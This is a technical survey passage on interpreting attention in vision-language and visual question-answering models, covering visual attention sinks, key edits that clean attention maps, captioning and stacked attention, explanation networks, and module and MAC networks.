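In a vision-language model, the sink can be a patch of the picture. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) mapped attention in LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model, and found that the same few patches received high attention whether the word was "knife" or "cup". Most of these patches were in the background. Their vectors had very large values in the same components as the text sink's vector, so Kang and colleagues used the size of those components to identify visual sinks. Blocking attention to the visual sinks barely affected the model's performance, while blocking attention to the same number of random patches lowered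 it a lot.

Kang and colleagues treated the attention weight on sinks as a surplus that could be moved to the image. Their method first selects heads that put at least 20 percent of their attention on the image, with a large enough share of that on patches that are not sinks. In those heads, it takes 60 percent of the weight from every sink, in both text and image, and divides it among the non-sink patches in proportion to their existing weights.

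Suppose a head gives 0.5 of its attention to the text sink, 0.2 to a visual sink, and 0.2 and 0.1 to two ordinary patches. The method takes 60% of the 0.7 held by the sinks, which is 0.42, and divides it between the ordinary patches in proportion to their original weights. Their weights rise to 0.48 and 0.24, 2.4 times their original values.

The method improved the scores of six models on every benchmark tested, usually by a few points or less. LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 62.0 to 63.5 on one general test of visual questions and from 50.0 to 53.7 on another. When the method was applied to all heads instead of the selected ones, the model could no longer produce answers and scored zero. One would expect this if the sinks were usefully keeping the output of many heads low.

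### A sink as a key that points the wrong way

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) investigates what makes a patch become a sink in ten vision-language models from four families (Qwen3-VL, InternVL, Pixtral and Gemma-4). Its main test set, V\*, asks about small details in large photographs and marks the relevant object with a box. The box covers less than half a percent of the image tokens.

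An image token counted as a sink if it lay outside the box and received at least 100 times the average attention per image token. In seven models, sinks received between a quarter and four fifths of the attention within the image at the layer where their share was largest. The sinks seem to depend mainly on the language model. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have the same image encoder but different language models, and their sinks received 2 and 24 percent of the attention, respectively.

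The researchers then compared the direction of each image token's key with that of the text sink's key. They first subtracted the average key of the image tokens from both. Call the results d_j for image token j and d_t for the text sink. The measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$c_j=\frac{\langle d_j,d_t\rangle}{\|d_j\|\,\|d_t\|}$$

where the angle brackets mean a dot product and the double bars a length. It is 1 when the two keys point the same way relative to the average and 0 when they are unrelated. In all seven models it separated sinks from other image tokens almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.99. The overall size of a token's vector, a simpler version of the sign that Kang and colleagues relied on, worked in some families but had an AUC as low as 0.25 in Gemma-4.

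To test whether the direction causes the attention, Zhang and colleagues changed keys in four of the models. Removing the text sink's direction from the sinks' keys cut the sinks' share of the image attention to zero, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. Pixtral needed the adjustment described below. When they gave the text sink's key to eight randomly chosen image tokens, those tokens received 91 to 97 percent of the image attention. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, although it comes from 20 images and one layer per model.

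### Editing the keys to clean the map

The same finding gives a way to remove sinks. Let û be a vector of length 1 in the direction of the text sink's key. For every image token whose similarity measure exceeds 0.5, the edit is

$$k_j\leftarrow k_j-\big(\langle k_j,\hat u\rangle-\text{median}_{j'}\langle k_{j'},\hat u\rangle\big)\,\hat u$$

This replaces the part of the key along û with the median for image tokens. For example, if û is (1, 0), a sink's key is (5, 1) and the median is 0.2, the new key is (0.2, 1). The rest of the key and all the queries and values stay the same. The edit uses the median instead of zero because Pixtral's image keys mostly point away from the text sink, so a key with nothing along û would still stand out.

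Four of the models with visual sinks use full attention, meaning every layer can reach the whole text: Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-4B, InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B. The edit had little effect on their answers. Accuracy changed by at most three percentage points, and the edited and original models gave the same answer to between 94 and 99 percent of the questions. The weight the visual sinks lost went back to the text sink rather than to the rest of the picture, which is why the title calls the sinks "borrowed".

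So little changed because the sinks' values are short, less than a tenth as long as a typical image token's. At the layer where the sinks were strongest, they received 29 to 77 percent of the attention within the image but supplied only 3 to 16 percent of the attention output, measured by length. Kobayashi and colleagues found the same mismatch for BERT's separator token.

The map changed much more than the answers did. Before the edit, the image token with the most attention never fell on the object the question was about. Afterwards it did in 16 percent of images for Pixtral-12B, 41 and 47 percent for the two Qwen models, and 72 percent for InternVL3.5-8B. The object moved up the ranking only because the sinks above it were gone, not because it gained any attention.

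Those figures are averages over many layers, which makes the original maps look worse than they can be. At its best layer, near the middle of the network, the unedited Qwen3-VL-8B put its highest weight on the object in 80 percent of images. A map from the right layer can therefore be good without cleaning, but sinks dominate the maps from later layers.

Deleting the largest weights from the map is a poor substitute for the edit. In the Qwen-based models with sinks, it recovered less than half of the improvement. In the models without strong sinks, 25 to 86 percent of the tokens with such large weights were on the object itself, so deleting them hid the object the map was supposed to show. A deletion test that relies on an uncleaned map may also waste deletions on patches that the model hardly uses.

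The edit can lower accuracy in some models. Qwen3-VL-2B has only weak sinks, and its accuracy fell from 68 to 61 percent because the edit accidentally created a new sink in an early layer. Restricting the edit to later layers fixed this.

### Gemma-4, where the sinks are not idle

The three Gemma-4 models also have image tokens that receive 63 to 81 percent of the image attention and whose keys point in a similar direction to the text sink's. But most layers in Gemma-4 can attend only to a limited stretch of recent tokens, and after a large image, the text sink is too far back for the question to attend to it. The image sinks appear only in these layers. When Zhang and colleagues shrank the image until the whole prompt fitted within that limit, attention to the strongest image token fell by two thirds or more. The smaller image also had less detail, so the drop can't be attributed to the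 shorter distance alone.

Gemma-4's sinks have values of ordinary size and supply most of the attention output in their layers. Removing their contribution drastically changes the direction of that output, while in the other four models the direction hardly changes. The key edit altered Gemma-4's outputs without clearing the map, so the researchers do not recommend it for that model.

So an attention map alone doesn't show whether a sink matters. The same bright patch in the background may be nearly irrelevant in Qwen3-VL and a major input in Gemma-4. Even in Gemma-4, a large contribution doesn't show that the patch carries information about the picture, because it could be supplying much the same vector whatever the image contains.

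### Was the attention misplaced?

Kang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues agree that most visual sinks contribute little, but disagree about whether moving attention from them to other inputs would help. Zhang and colleagues tried a version of the redistribution method on Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. It more than doubled the attention on the object in question, but accuracy did not change much, and it disturbed the outputs more than the key edit did.

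This is a reason to doubt that sink attention is misplaced, but it doesn't overturn the earlier gains. Kang and colleagues used older models and many more benchmarks, selected heads by a different rule, and took weight from the text sink as well. Taking weight from the text sink may also explain why redistribution in all heads was severely harmful in their study but harmless in the later one. Zhang and colleagues moved only the weight on visual sinks, so every head could still limit its output by attending to the text sink.

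In the worked example, redistribution also made the patches' contribution 2.4 times as large, so the gains may come from strengthening heads that respond to the image, whether or not their attention was wrong before. The redistributed map therefore describes a model that computes something different, which is a drawback for someone who wants to know what the original model did. The key edit changes the computation too, but in the four full-attention models it affects the output little enough that the cleaned map is a reasonable guide to the original.

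### Cropping by the cleaned map

Zhang and colleagues put the cleaned map to practical use. Vision-language models often shrink large photographs, which can make a small detail unreadable. Their method finds the region that matters and shows it to the model again at higher resolution:

1. Run the model once on the question with edited keys, only to obtain a cleaned map from two layers near the middle.
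2. Find the window with the most attention, one third as wide and one third as high as the image.
3. Let the original, unedited model reason in writing towards its answer. The first time it is very uncertain about the next word, cut the window out of the full-size photograph and insert it into the reasoning.

They tested ten models on four benchmarks. Accuracy rose in 39 of the 40 combinations, by 4.3 percentage points on average. That average includes the Gemma-4 models, for which the method uses an uncleaned map from the few layers that can reach the text sink. Most of the gain comes from the second view rather than from cleaning the map. In the 28 combinations where the researchers tried both kinds of map, accuracy rose by 4.1 points with crops from the cleaned map and by 2.9 points with crops from the raw map.

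The difference came from the models with visual sinks. For Qwen3-VL-8B on V\*, crops from the raw map missed the object 78 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for crops from the cleaned map. For Qwen3-VL-4B, crops from the raw map lowered accuracy on V\* by 2.1 points, while crops from the cleaned map raised it by 2.6. These results show that the cleaned map locates the relevant object better. They are weaker evidence about what the model used for its first answer, since a crop can help by supplying details the model could not make out before.

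## How does attention connect words with parts of an image?

The maps in those vision-language studies connect a word to patches of an image. Researchers had made this connection a decade earlier in programs that write captions, using the attention mechanism of Bahdanau and colleagues with image regions in place of source words.

### One map for each word of a caption

The captioning model in *Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) passes each picture through a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. One of the network's layers produces a 14 by 14 grid of vectors, each describing part of the picture. A recurrent decoder then writes the caption. Before each word, it scores all 196 vectors against its current state, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights, so every word has its own map of weights over the picture.

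Xu and colleagues used the weights in two ways. Soft attention mixes the vectors in proportion to their weights, as in translation. Hard attention treats the weights as probabilities and picks a single region at random. Suppose two regions have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Soft attention passes on (0.7, 0.3) every time, while hard attention passes on (1, 0) in 70 percent of runs and (0, 1) in the rest. The region that hard attention picks is a stricter record of what the network used at that step, because none of the image's other 195 vectors enter.

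Hard attention is more difficult to train because the gradient used for training can't be computed directly through a random choice. Xu and colleagues estimated it from sampled choices, making the model favor those that made the correct caption more likely. On the largest of their three caption collections, hard attention scored 25.0 on a version of BLEU and soft attention scored 24.3.

"Show, Attend and Tell" draws a soft map by enlarging the grid of weights 16 times and blurring it. The map looks more precise than it is because the 196 vectors describe heavily overlapping areas of the image. The paper reports that the maps matched human intuition and were helpful for guessing why some captions were wrong. If the program writes "clock" where there is no clock, a reader can use the map for that word to choose a region to inspect.

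The maps also leave out parts of the computation. The decoder's starting state comes from the average of all 196 vectors, so any word can draw on the whole image. The soft version also multiplies the weighted mix of vectors by a number β, which the decoder computes before each word. If β is 0.05, the word probably depends more on the preceding words than on the image, even if its map is sharp. Training also penalized the soft version for giving regions unequal total weight over a caption, so a region may get a high weight partly because earlier words gave it little.

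### Querying the image twice

A question about an image can depend on several objects. Yang, He and colleagues (2015), in *Stacked Attention Networks for Image Question Answering*, let the network query the image more than once. It turns the question into a vector v_Q and the image into 196 region vectors v_i. On pass k it computes

$$p_i^k=\text{softmax}_i\big(w_k^{\top}\tanh(W_kv_i+U_ku^{k-1}+b_k)\big),\qquad u^k=u^{k-1}+\sum_ip_i^kv_i$$

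with u⁰ = v_Q. The first query is the question alone. The network adds the weighted mix of regions to it, so the second query also contains what the first pass found. A classifier chooses the answer from the final u.

One test question was "what is the color of the horns", about a picture of a woman wearing horns. The first attention map covers the woman, the second narrows to her head, and the network answers "red". This looks like two-step reasoning, although the network's design does not require the first pass to find the woman, as a modular network's design might. Adding the second pass raised accuracy on one large collection from 60.7 to 61.6 percent, and a third did not help.

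The second map is also only part of what the classifier receives. Substituting the first update into the second gives

$$u^2=v_Q+\sum_i(p_i^1+p_i^2)\,v_i$$

Suppose the first pass puts weights of 0.6 on the woman's body and 0.3 on the horns, and the second puts 0.1 and 0.8. The classifier then gets the body with a total weight of 0.7 and the horns with 1.1, so the horns outweigh the body by much less than in the second map.

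The classifier also receives the question vector. On a large collection of visual questions, a model given only the question answered 78.2 percent of the yes/no questions correctly, compared with 79.3 percent for the stacked attention network. An attention map for a yes/no question can highlight the relevant part of the image even when the image contributed almost nothing to the answer.

An attention map can highlight the right region even when the network's answer is wrong. Yang and colleagues examined 100 of the network's errors. The attention was on the right region in 42 of them and on the wrong region in 22. The rest had ambiguous or incorrect labels.

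### Letting the image weight the words

People can ask how many horses a picture contains in several ways, but the words "how many horses" carry nearly all of the meaning each time. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Question-Image Co-Attention for Visual Question Answering*, therefore had the image weight the words as well as the words weight the image. If the columns of Q are the word vectors and those of V the region vectors, the network first computes

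$$C=\tanh(Q^{\top}W_bV)$$

Each entry of C measures how well one word matches one region. The network then uses C to carry information both ways:

$$a^v=\text{softmax}\big(w_v^{\top}\tanh(W_vV+W_qQC)\big)$$

$$a^q=\text{softmax}\big(w_q^{\top}\tanh(W_qQ+W_vVC^{\top})\big)$$

Here a^v holds the weights on image regions and a^q holds the weights on words. A second version computes the weights in sequence. It summarizes the question, uses that summary to weight the image regions, and then uses the weighted image to weight the words.

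In the published examples, one attention map highlights phrases such as "what color" in the question, and another highlights the bird in the picture. The matches between individual words and regions are in the matrix C, not in these maps. C has one entry for each word-region pair, so a question of eight words and an image of 196 regions produce 1,568 entries.

The network weights both the image and the question at three levels (single words, phrases and the whole question), so each answer comes with six maps. Lu and colleagues retrained it with equal weights at one level at a time. Accuracy fell from 57.0 to 55.3 percent without attention at the question level, but only to 56.7 percent without it at the phrase level and 56.8 percent at the word level. The word-level maps are easy to read because they mostly highlight objects such as heads and birds, but attention at that level matters least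 to accuracy. A network that weighted only the image scored 55.9 percent.

### A network that points and writes a reason

A map shows a place but not what about the place mattered. Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Explanations*, built a network that also writes a reason. Their Pointing and Justification model has two separate attention steps:

1. The answering step combines the question with the image vectors, computes weights over a 14 by 14 grid, and uses the weighted mix to choose an answer.
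2. The explaining step combines the image, the question and the chosen answer, computes new weights, and passes the new mix to a recurrent network that writes a justification.

When asked "Is this a healthy meal?" about an image of a hot dog, the model answered "no", mentioned the hot dog and its toppings, and pointed to the hot dog.

To train the model, Park and colleagues collected 41,817 written justifications for 32,886 questions and answers about images, and 54,090 for 18,030 photographs of activities such as mowing a lawn. They avoided questions like "What is the color of the banana?" because people find the answers hard to explain. The model learned only from answers and written reasons, without being shown where to point. For testing, people outlined the parts of an image that best justified the answer.

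| Measure | Visual questions | Activities |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of answering map with people's outlines | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Rank correlation of explaining map with people's outlines | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Justifications judged at least as good as a person's, with explaining attention | 45.1% | 38.2% |
| The same, without explaining attention | 40.1% | 21.4% |

Learning to write reasons produced a map closer to where people would point, and pointing made the reasons better. Both are gains in plausibility.

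### Whether the explaining map reports on the answering map

The explaining step receives the image, the question and the predicted answer, but not the answering weights. If someone moved the answering attention in a picture of a skier from the skis to the sky, and the answer stayed "skiing", the explaining map and the written reason would not change. The explaining map accurately records which parts of the image the network attended to while writing its justification, but it has no direct link to what the network attended to while answering.

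In *Attentive Explanations*, an earlier version of the same work, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2016) compared the answering map with the explaining map. They found a rank correlation of 0.46 for visual questions, which they call high alignment. Some agreement is likely anyway, because both steps start from the same combination of image and question. In one skiing picture, the answering map focused on the skis and legs, while the explaining map highlighted other evidence that the written explanation mentioned. The researchers distinguish introspective explanations, which reflect how a network decided, from justifications, which give evidence for the decision in terms that people accept. They concede that the written text may not reflect the decision process.

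For visual questions, the answering part of the network was trained first, and in one set-up its parameters were then frozen. In that set-up, learning to explain could not change how the network answered, so the hope that joint training makes a network more interpretable does not apply.

Wrong answers show how the model's explanations can mislead. When asked "Should we stop?" about an image of a red light, the model answered "no" and wrote "Because the light is green". Park and colleagues suggest that it mistook the red light for a green one. It may have, but the explanation could also have come from the answer "no", which the explaining step had already received, since a green light is the usual reason for not stopping. In the 2016 version, 29.7 percent of the justifications for visual questions were exact copies of sentences from the training data.

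The explanations did help people guess whether the model had answered correctly. Park and colleagues showed participants the image, the question and the correct answer, but not the model's answer. Participants guessed right 57.5 percent of the time without an explanation and 70.0 percent with one. For this to work, the explanation only had to fit the model's answer, since anyone who reads about a green light can infer that the model said "no".

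### Checking a sentence against a picture

In visual entailment, a network classifies whether a picture supports a sentence, contradicts it or leaves it open. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2019), in *Visual Entailment*, built 529,527 training pairs from a collection of image captions paired with sentences that people had written to follow from, contradict or go beyond them. The researchers replaced each caption with its photograph. Their network applies self-attention within the sentence and within the image, then uses the sentence to weight the image regions.

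For "A human playing guitar", the attention weights were concentrated on the guitar, and the network output "entailment". For "Two children are swimming in the ocean", the weights were concentrated on the children and the sand, and the network output "contradiction". The attention map shows both the guitar and the sand as bright areas, although the guitar is evidence for the first sentence and the sand is evidence against the second.

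The network chose the right label 71.2 percent of the time. A version that saw only the sentence reached 66.7 percent, while guessing among the three equally common labels would give 33 percent. People tend to write contradictions in recognizable ways, which a network can learn without any picture. So the network could have chosen many of its labels from the sentence alone, whatever the map highlighted. Xie and colleagues presented two maps as examples but did not test whether hiding the guitar or the sand changes the label.

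*Fine-Grained Visual Entailment* (Thomas, Zhang and Chang, 2022) describes a network that labels each part of a sentence separately to distinguish support from contradiction. For example, it could mark "children" as supported by an image and "swimming" as contradicted. The network learned from labels for whole sentences and was right about 68.2 percent of the parts that people had labelled.

### Training attention on marked regions

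If a model's attention does not fall where people expect, its designers can train it to. Zhang, Niebles and Soto (2018) did this in *Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Visual Grounding from Attention Supervision Mining*. They used Visual Genome, a collection of images in which people had already drawn boxes around objects and described regions, so they did not have to pay anyone to mark regions. For the question "What are the people doing?" and the answer "Talking", their program looks for the region whose description shares the most nouns and verbs with the question and answer, requiring at least two matches. It selects object boxes in a similar way. About 700,000 of a million questions received a target map for training attention.

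Training then minimizes

$$\text{CE}(A,\hat A)+\alpha(t)\,\text{KL}(C_{gt},C_v),\qquad \alpha(t)=\tfrac12\Big(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{t_{max}}\Big)$$

The first term measures the error in the answer, and the second measures how far the attention C_v is from the target C_gt. The factor α(t) falls from 1 to 0 during training because the targets are partly subjective and the researchers wanted the network to be able to depart from them. They applied this method to several existing networks, including MCB and MFH, and compared the networks' attention maps with two sets of human maps. In one set, people had uncovered the parts of a blurred image they needed to answer the question, and the other set was the outlines that Park and colleagues collected.

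| Network | Agreement with uncovered areas | Agreement with outlines | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCB | 0.276 | 0.261 | 62.27% |
| MCB, target maps with α fixed at 1 | 0.580 | 0.396 | 60.51% |
| MCB, target maps with α falling to 0 | 0.517 | 0.375 | 62.24% |
| MFH | 0.354 | 0.350 | 66.17% |
| MFH, target maps with α falling to 0 | 0.483 | 0.376 | 66.31% |

Agreement is again the rank correlation, which was 0.623 between people on the uncovered areas. Constant pressure on the attention lowered MCB's accuracy by almost two points. With decreasing pressure, accuracy hardly changed, while agreement nearly doubled on the first set. The network can evidently answer about equally well with quite different maps, so a map's resemblance to human maps is a poor indicator of how well the network answers.

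The less obvious drawback of training on marked regions is similar to the problem with ExpNet's human targets. The attention map tends to fall on the sensible object because it was trained to, even if the answer still depends on the background. This makes the map look more plausible but somewhat less useful for catching such mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues' maps have one advantage over Park and colleagues' explaining maps: the weights in Zhang's maps still determine which image vectors enter the answer. Another point in their favour is that MCB's agreement stayed at 0.517 after the pressure had faded, so attention to sensible regions at least suits the task. But the vectors overlap and the question reaches the classifier separately, so the answer may still depend on something else. Deleting the marked regions could settle this, but the study did not test it.

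### Drawing a map from a current vision-language model

In *The Quest for Visual Understanding*, Pandey, Bodo and colleagues (2025) trace how transformers replaced these purpose-built designs. In a typical current vision-language model, an encoder turns the image into vectors, another component converts them into the form that the language model uses for words, and the model puts them in one sequence with the text. Ordinary self-attention runs over the whole sequence, so there is no separate step in which words query the image. The image tokens come first, so every text token can attend to them. A single softmax covers image and text, so the weights on the image sum to less than 1.

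*Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs* describes the standard method for making an attention map. The method takes one text token's weights on the image tokens in one layer and head, arranges them in the rows and columns of the original image patches, and enlarges the grid to the size of the picture. Qwen3-VL-8B has 36 layers with 32 heads each, so each text token has 1,152 maps. A 20-token question with a 30-token answer has 57,600 maps in total.

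A caption network such as Xu and colleagues' has one attention map per word, but in a VLM, researchers must first choose which token's attention to examine. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, use the last token of the text input, because information flows from earlier tokens to later ones and the last token can summarize the whole sentence. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) averages over the text tokens instead. For a word in the answer, researchers can read the weights at the wrong position, a risk that also arises with Kobayashi and colleagues' alignments. The model produces "dog" from the position of the token before it, so the weights at the position of "dog" help predict the token after it.

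Researchers also disagree about which layers to examine. *ChartGaze* (2025) averages attention over all the heads in the first few layers, citing evidence that image and text exchange information early. *RECAP* (2026) finds that the heads that attend to the image again during reasoning are mostly in the middle layers of three models.

The heads are the hardest choice. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Kang and colleagues found the average over heads too noisy to locate objects. They kept heads that put enough of their attention on the image, then looked for compact maps. To measure compactness, they marked the patches with above-average weight, grouped neighbouring ones into clusters, and computed the spatial entropy

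$$H=-\sum_iP(C_i)\log P(C_i)$$

where P(C_i) is the share of marked patches in cluster i. One cluster gives 0, and two equal clusters give 0.69. Maps from just three heads located described objects with a score of 86.5 on one benchmark, close to the 87.0 of Shikra-7B, a model trained to draw boxes. But the rule favours tidy maps, and a head that gathers evidence from scattered patches would fail it even if the answer depended on that head.

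In the examples in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026), however, the average attention over all heads does concentrate on the described object. When the researchers leave out 20 particular heads, most of that concentration disappears and the model draws its box in the wrong place.

To find heads whose attention moves to the part of an image being asked about, Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, showed Qwen3-VL-8B six-panel comic strips, asked about each panel in turn, and scored every head by the attention weight it put on that panel. They used the raw weights because rescaling each head's image attention to sum to 1 would make a head that almost ignores the picture look perfectly focused. The same problem affects any attention map scaled so that its brightest patch is always white. One remedy is to report the share of attention that goes to the whole image, which *Examining Vision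 Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* (2025) calculates by averaging over all heads and layers.

The highest-scoring heads were mostly in layers 20 to 28. When Gandikota and Bau forced the top 100 to attend to a chosen panel, the model's answer described that panel 83.1 percent of the time, compared with 16.7 percent expected by chance. Doing the same with random heads did not redirect the answer. They also ranked the heads by Kang and colleagues' criteria and by a third method, which identifies heads with unusually high attention to the image. Only 13 heads appeared in the top 100 of all three rankings.

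## How can a network's design force it to work through intermediate questions?

Nothing in the design of a current vision-language model makes its answer depend on the steps its attention maps may appear to show. Between 2015 and 2020, researchers tried to design networks whose answers did depend on such steps. To find the colour of the cube beside a sphere, these networks would have to locate the sphere, then the cube, and then read off the colour. Other methods have since replaced these networks, but the networks are still relevant here because their builders claimed that attention could report a network's steps, and researchers checked that claim in detail.

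### A different network for each question

A stacked attention network queries the image twice, whatever the question is. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, instead assembled a new network for every question out of small reusable networks called modules. There are five types:

- An *attend* module finds one kind of thing, such as dogs, and produces an attention map.
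- A *re-attend* module moves the attention, for example upwards for "above".
- A *combine* module merges two maps, for example by keeping only their overlap.
- A *classify* module takes the image and a map and chooses a label, such as a colour.
- A *measure* module takes only a map and answers "yes", "no" or a number.

A standard grammar parser analyses the question, and the resulting parse determines how the modules connect. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?", one *attend* module maps the red shapes and another maps the circles. A *re-attend* module shifts the circle map to the area above the circles, a *combine* module keeps the places that are in both maps, and a *measure* module checks whether anything is left. The *measure* module never receives the image, so its answer has to come from the combined map. The numbers in a map don't have to sum to 1, so a map can be empty.

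Andreas and colleagues trained the modules together, using only images, questions and answers. They stress that a module's name is a notational convenience. The "cat" module becomes a cat detector during training only if that helps the network answer. Using the same module in every question that mentions cats encourages this, because the module has to work in all of them.

On 244 yes/no questions about simple coloured shapes, the modules answered correctly 90.6 percent of the time, compared with 65.3 percent for a network without modules and 63.0 percent for always giving the more common answer. When the researchers left the longest questions out of the training data, the modules still answered 89.7 percent of them correctly.

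Photographs were much harder for the modules, which alone scored 42.7 percent on a large collection of visual questions, less than the 48.8 percent of a network given only the question. So Andreas and colleagues combined the modules' prediction with that of a recurrent network that processes the question, which raised the score to 54.8 percent. But this lets the system bypass the modules. If someone asks for the colour of a bear, the recurrent network can favour "brown" whatever the maps show.

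The parser can also give the network the wrong task. For example, it reduced "Are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" to a query about "people" and "likely", and dropped "work". *Learning to Reason* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2017) replaced the parser with a network that learns to predict the layout.

### Following a question through its masks

Some later module networks gained accuracy by passing long vectors between modules, but people can't read these vectors as maps. Mascharka, Tran and colleagues (2018) went back to maps in *Transparency by Design*. Most of their modules pass on only an attention mask, which has one number between 0 and 1 for each position in the image. A sigmoid function computes each number separately, so two cars in a picture can both get 1, whereas softmax would give them 0.5 each.

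They used CLEVR, a collection of computer-drawn scenes with cubes, spheres and cylinders and 700,000 training questions. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *New artificial intelligence system solves problems through human reasoning* describes how the network answers "What color is the large metal cube?" Suppose the scene contains the four objects below. Ideal masks would have these values:

| Module | Large red metal cube | Large metal sphere | Large rubber cube | Small metal cube |
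|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Metal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cube | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each module multiplies the image's vectors by the mask it receives, then computes a new mask from the result. The "large" module has already masked out the small cube, so the "metal" module gets almost nothing from it. A final module extracts the colour of the one remaining object, and the network answers "red".

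Other modules move attention to one side of an object or find everything of the same colour. The modules for "and" and "or" take the minimum and maximum of two masks. The researchers fixed these two operations by hand, so training can't change them.

The same type of module extracts colours and does the counting, and it produces long vectors, so an observer can see which objects the network selected but not how it counted them. The list of steps also came from outside the network. CLEVR supplies a program of operations for each question, and Mascharka and colleagues trained their network on those programs, then used an existing program generator for the test. The network did have to learn the masks without labels.

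The first version answered 98.7 percent of the test questions correctly, but its masks contained faint patches of attention on the background. Mascharka and colleagues suspected that training left these patches in place because later modules ignored them, so they added a small penalty on the size of the mask values. They also doubled the masks' resolution from 14 by 14 to 28 by 28 positions, because the coarser masks could not separate objects that were close together.

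They scored the masks by how often the centre of an attended region fell on a correct object (precision) and how many of the correct objects the masks found (recall).

| Version | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| With penalty | 98.5% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| With penalty and finer masks | 99.1% | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Cleaning the masks more than doubled their precision but slightly lowered accuracy, so the accuracy gain to 99.1 percent came with the finer resolution. The masks still helped, because looking at them revealed the problem. The precision scores cover only modules that detect a property such as "large" or "metal", not those that relate objects to one another.

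The masks also showed a fault in what the network had learned. Mascharka and colleagues trained it on scenes in which cubes came in four colours and cylinders in four others, then tested it with the colours swapped. Accuracy fell from 98.8 to 75.4 percent. The mask for "cube" missed a cyan cube and put some attention on a brown cylinder, but the mask for "brown" was correct. The "cube" module had evidently learned to detect something more like "cube in a familiar colour".

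### One step of a MAC network

In *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning*, Hudson and Manning (2018) wanted explicit reasoning steps without a parser, ready-made programs or specialized modules. Their MAC network (for memory, attention and composition) repeats one general-purpose cell, 12 times in the main experiments. At step i, the cell keeps a control vector c_i, which represents the current operation, and a memory vector m_i, which holds the result so far. The cell has three units, and Marois, Jayram and colleagues (2018) give the full equations for them in *On transfer learning using a MAC model variant*.

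The control unit puts attention weights on the words of the question. Let h_s be the vector for word s, and let q_i be a version of the whole question that the network computes specifically for step i. Leaving out constants that softmax ignores, the unit computes

$$a_i=W_c[c_{i-1};q_i]+b_c,\qquad \alpha_{is}=\text{softmax}_s\big(w_c^{\top}(a_i\odot h_s)\big),\qquad c_i=\sum_s\alpha_{is}h_s$$

where the semicolon means that the network joins two vectors end to end. The read unit then puts weights on the image regions k_j. It first compares each region with the memory, then adds the region itself back in, so that the network can also pick up facts unrelated to its last result:

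$$I_{ij}=(W_mm_{i-1}+b_m)\odot(W_kk_j+b_k),\qquad I'_{ij}=W_I[I_{ij};k_j]+b_I$$

$$\beta_{ij}=\text{softmax}_j\big(w_r^{\top}(c_i\odot I'_{ij})\big),\qquad r_i=\sum_j\beta_{ij}k_j$$

The write unit combines what the cell has just read with the old memory:

$$m_i=W_w[r_i;m_{i-1}]+b_w$$

Each step therefore produces two sets of attention weights, α over the words and β over the image. In Hudson and Manning's example, the question leads to a purple cylinder without mentioning it. The first step attends to a tiny blue block, the second to the sphere in front of it, and the third to the cylinder.

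The network reached 98.9 percent accuracy on CLEVR. Giving each cell the complete question, instead of a weighted mix of its words, lowered accuracy by 18.5 percent, so the network's performance depends substantially on splitting up the question. By contrast, using equal weights had lowered the accuracy of Yang and colleagues' document classifiers only slightly.

This network can also bypass the intermediate steps, because its final classifier receives the question as well as the last memory. Hudson and Manning included the question because some questions refer to things that are not in the image. The shortcut is of limited use on CLEVR, where a network that sees only the questions answers 46.8 percent correctly. It would help more with photographs, where the answer can often be guessed from the question alone.

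An optional gate lets a cell keep most of its old memory:

$$m_i=\sigma(c'_i)\,m_{i-1}+\big(1-\sigma(c'_i)\big)\,m'_i$$

Here m′_i is the newly computed memory and c′_i is a number calculated from the control. If σ(c′_i) is 0.95, only 5 percent of m′_i enters the memory, no matter how sharp the attention map for that step is.

### Who asks the sub-questions?

The control unit in a MAC network receives the question and the previous control, but never the memory or the image. For a given question, the weights on the words are therefore the same for every picture, and the network can't choose its next step based on what it has just found. For example, it can't decide to look for a sphere because it found the block. *Learning Dynamics of Attention* (2019) points out that the official code doesn't even use the previous control.

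Selvakumar, Ramamoorthy and colleagues (2018) adapted the design to text in *Compositional Attention Networks for Interpretability in Natural Language Question Answering*. Their control unit also receives the memory, and their read unit attends to a short story instead of an image. On bAbI, a collection of 20 kinds of simple, artificially generated reasoning problems, removing the memory from the control unit sharply lowered performance.

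One question was "What is Jessica afraid of?" The researchers describe the network as first answering "What is Jessica?", finding that she is a mouse, and then answering "What are mice afraid of?"

The network computed weights on the words of the question and the story, and people wrote the two queries from the pattern of those weights. The word "mice" does not occur in the question, so the second query combines attention to the question with information about Jessica from the story. This reading is plausible, and it fits the finding that more than two steps brought no lasting benefit on bAbI. But the same weights would fit a network that had learned to connect names, animals and fears without anything resembling a question. Selvakumar and colleagues write of following the "breadcrumbs of attention", and concede that the network does not directly provide a reason for its answer.

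Such attention patterns can be only loosely tied to the network's answer. Marois and colleagues trained a MAC network on CLEVR scenes with restricted colours, then asked it about the shape of a grey cylinder. The network attended to the right object but made a mistake afterwards, answering "cube" because it had seen grey cubes but no grey cylinders in training.

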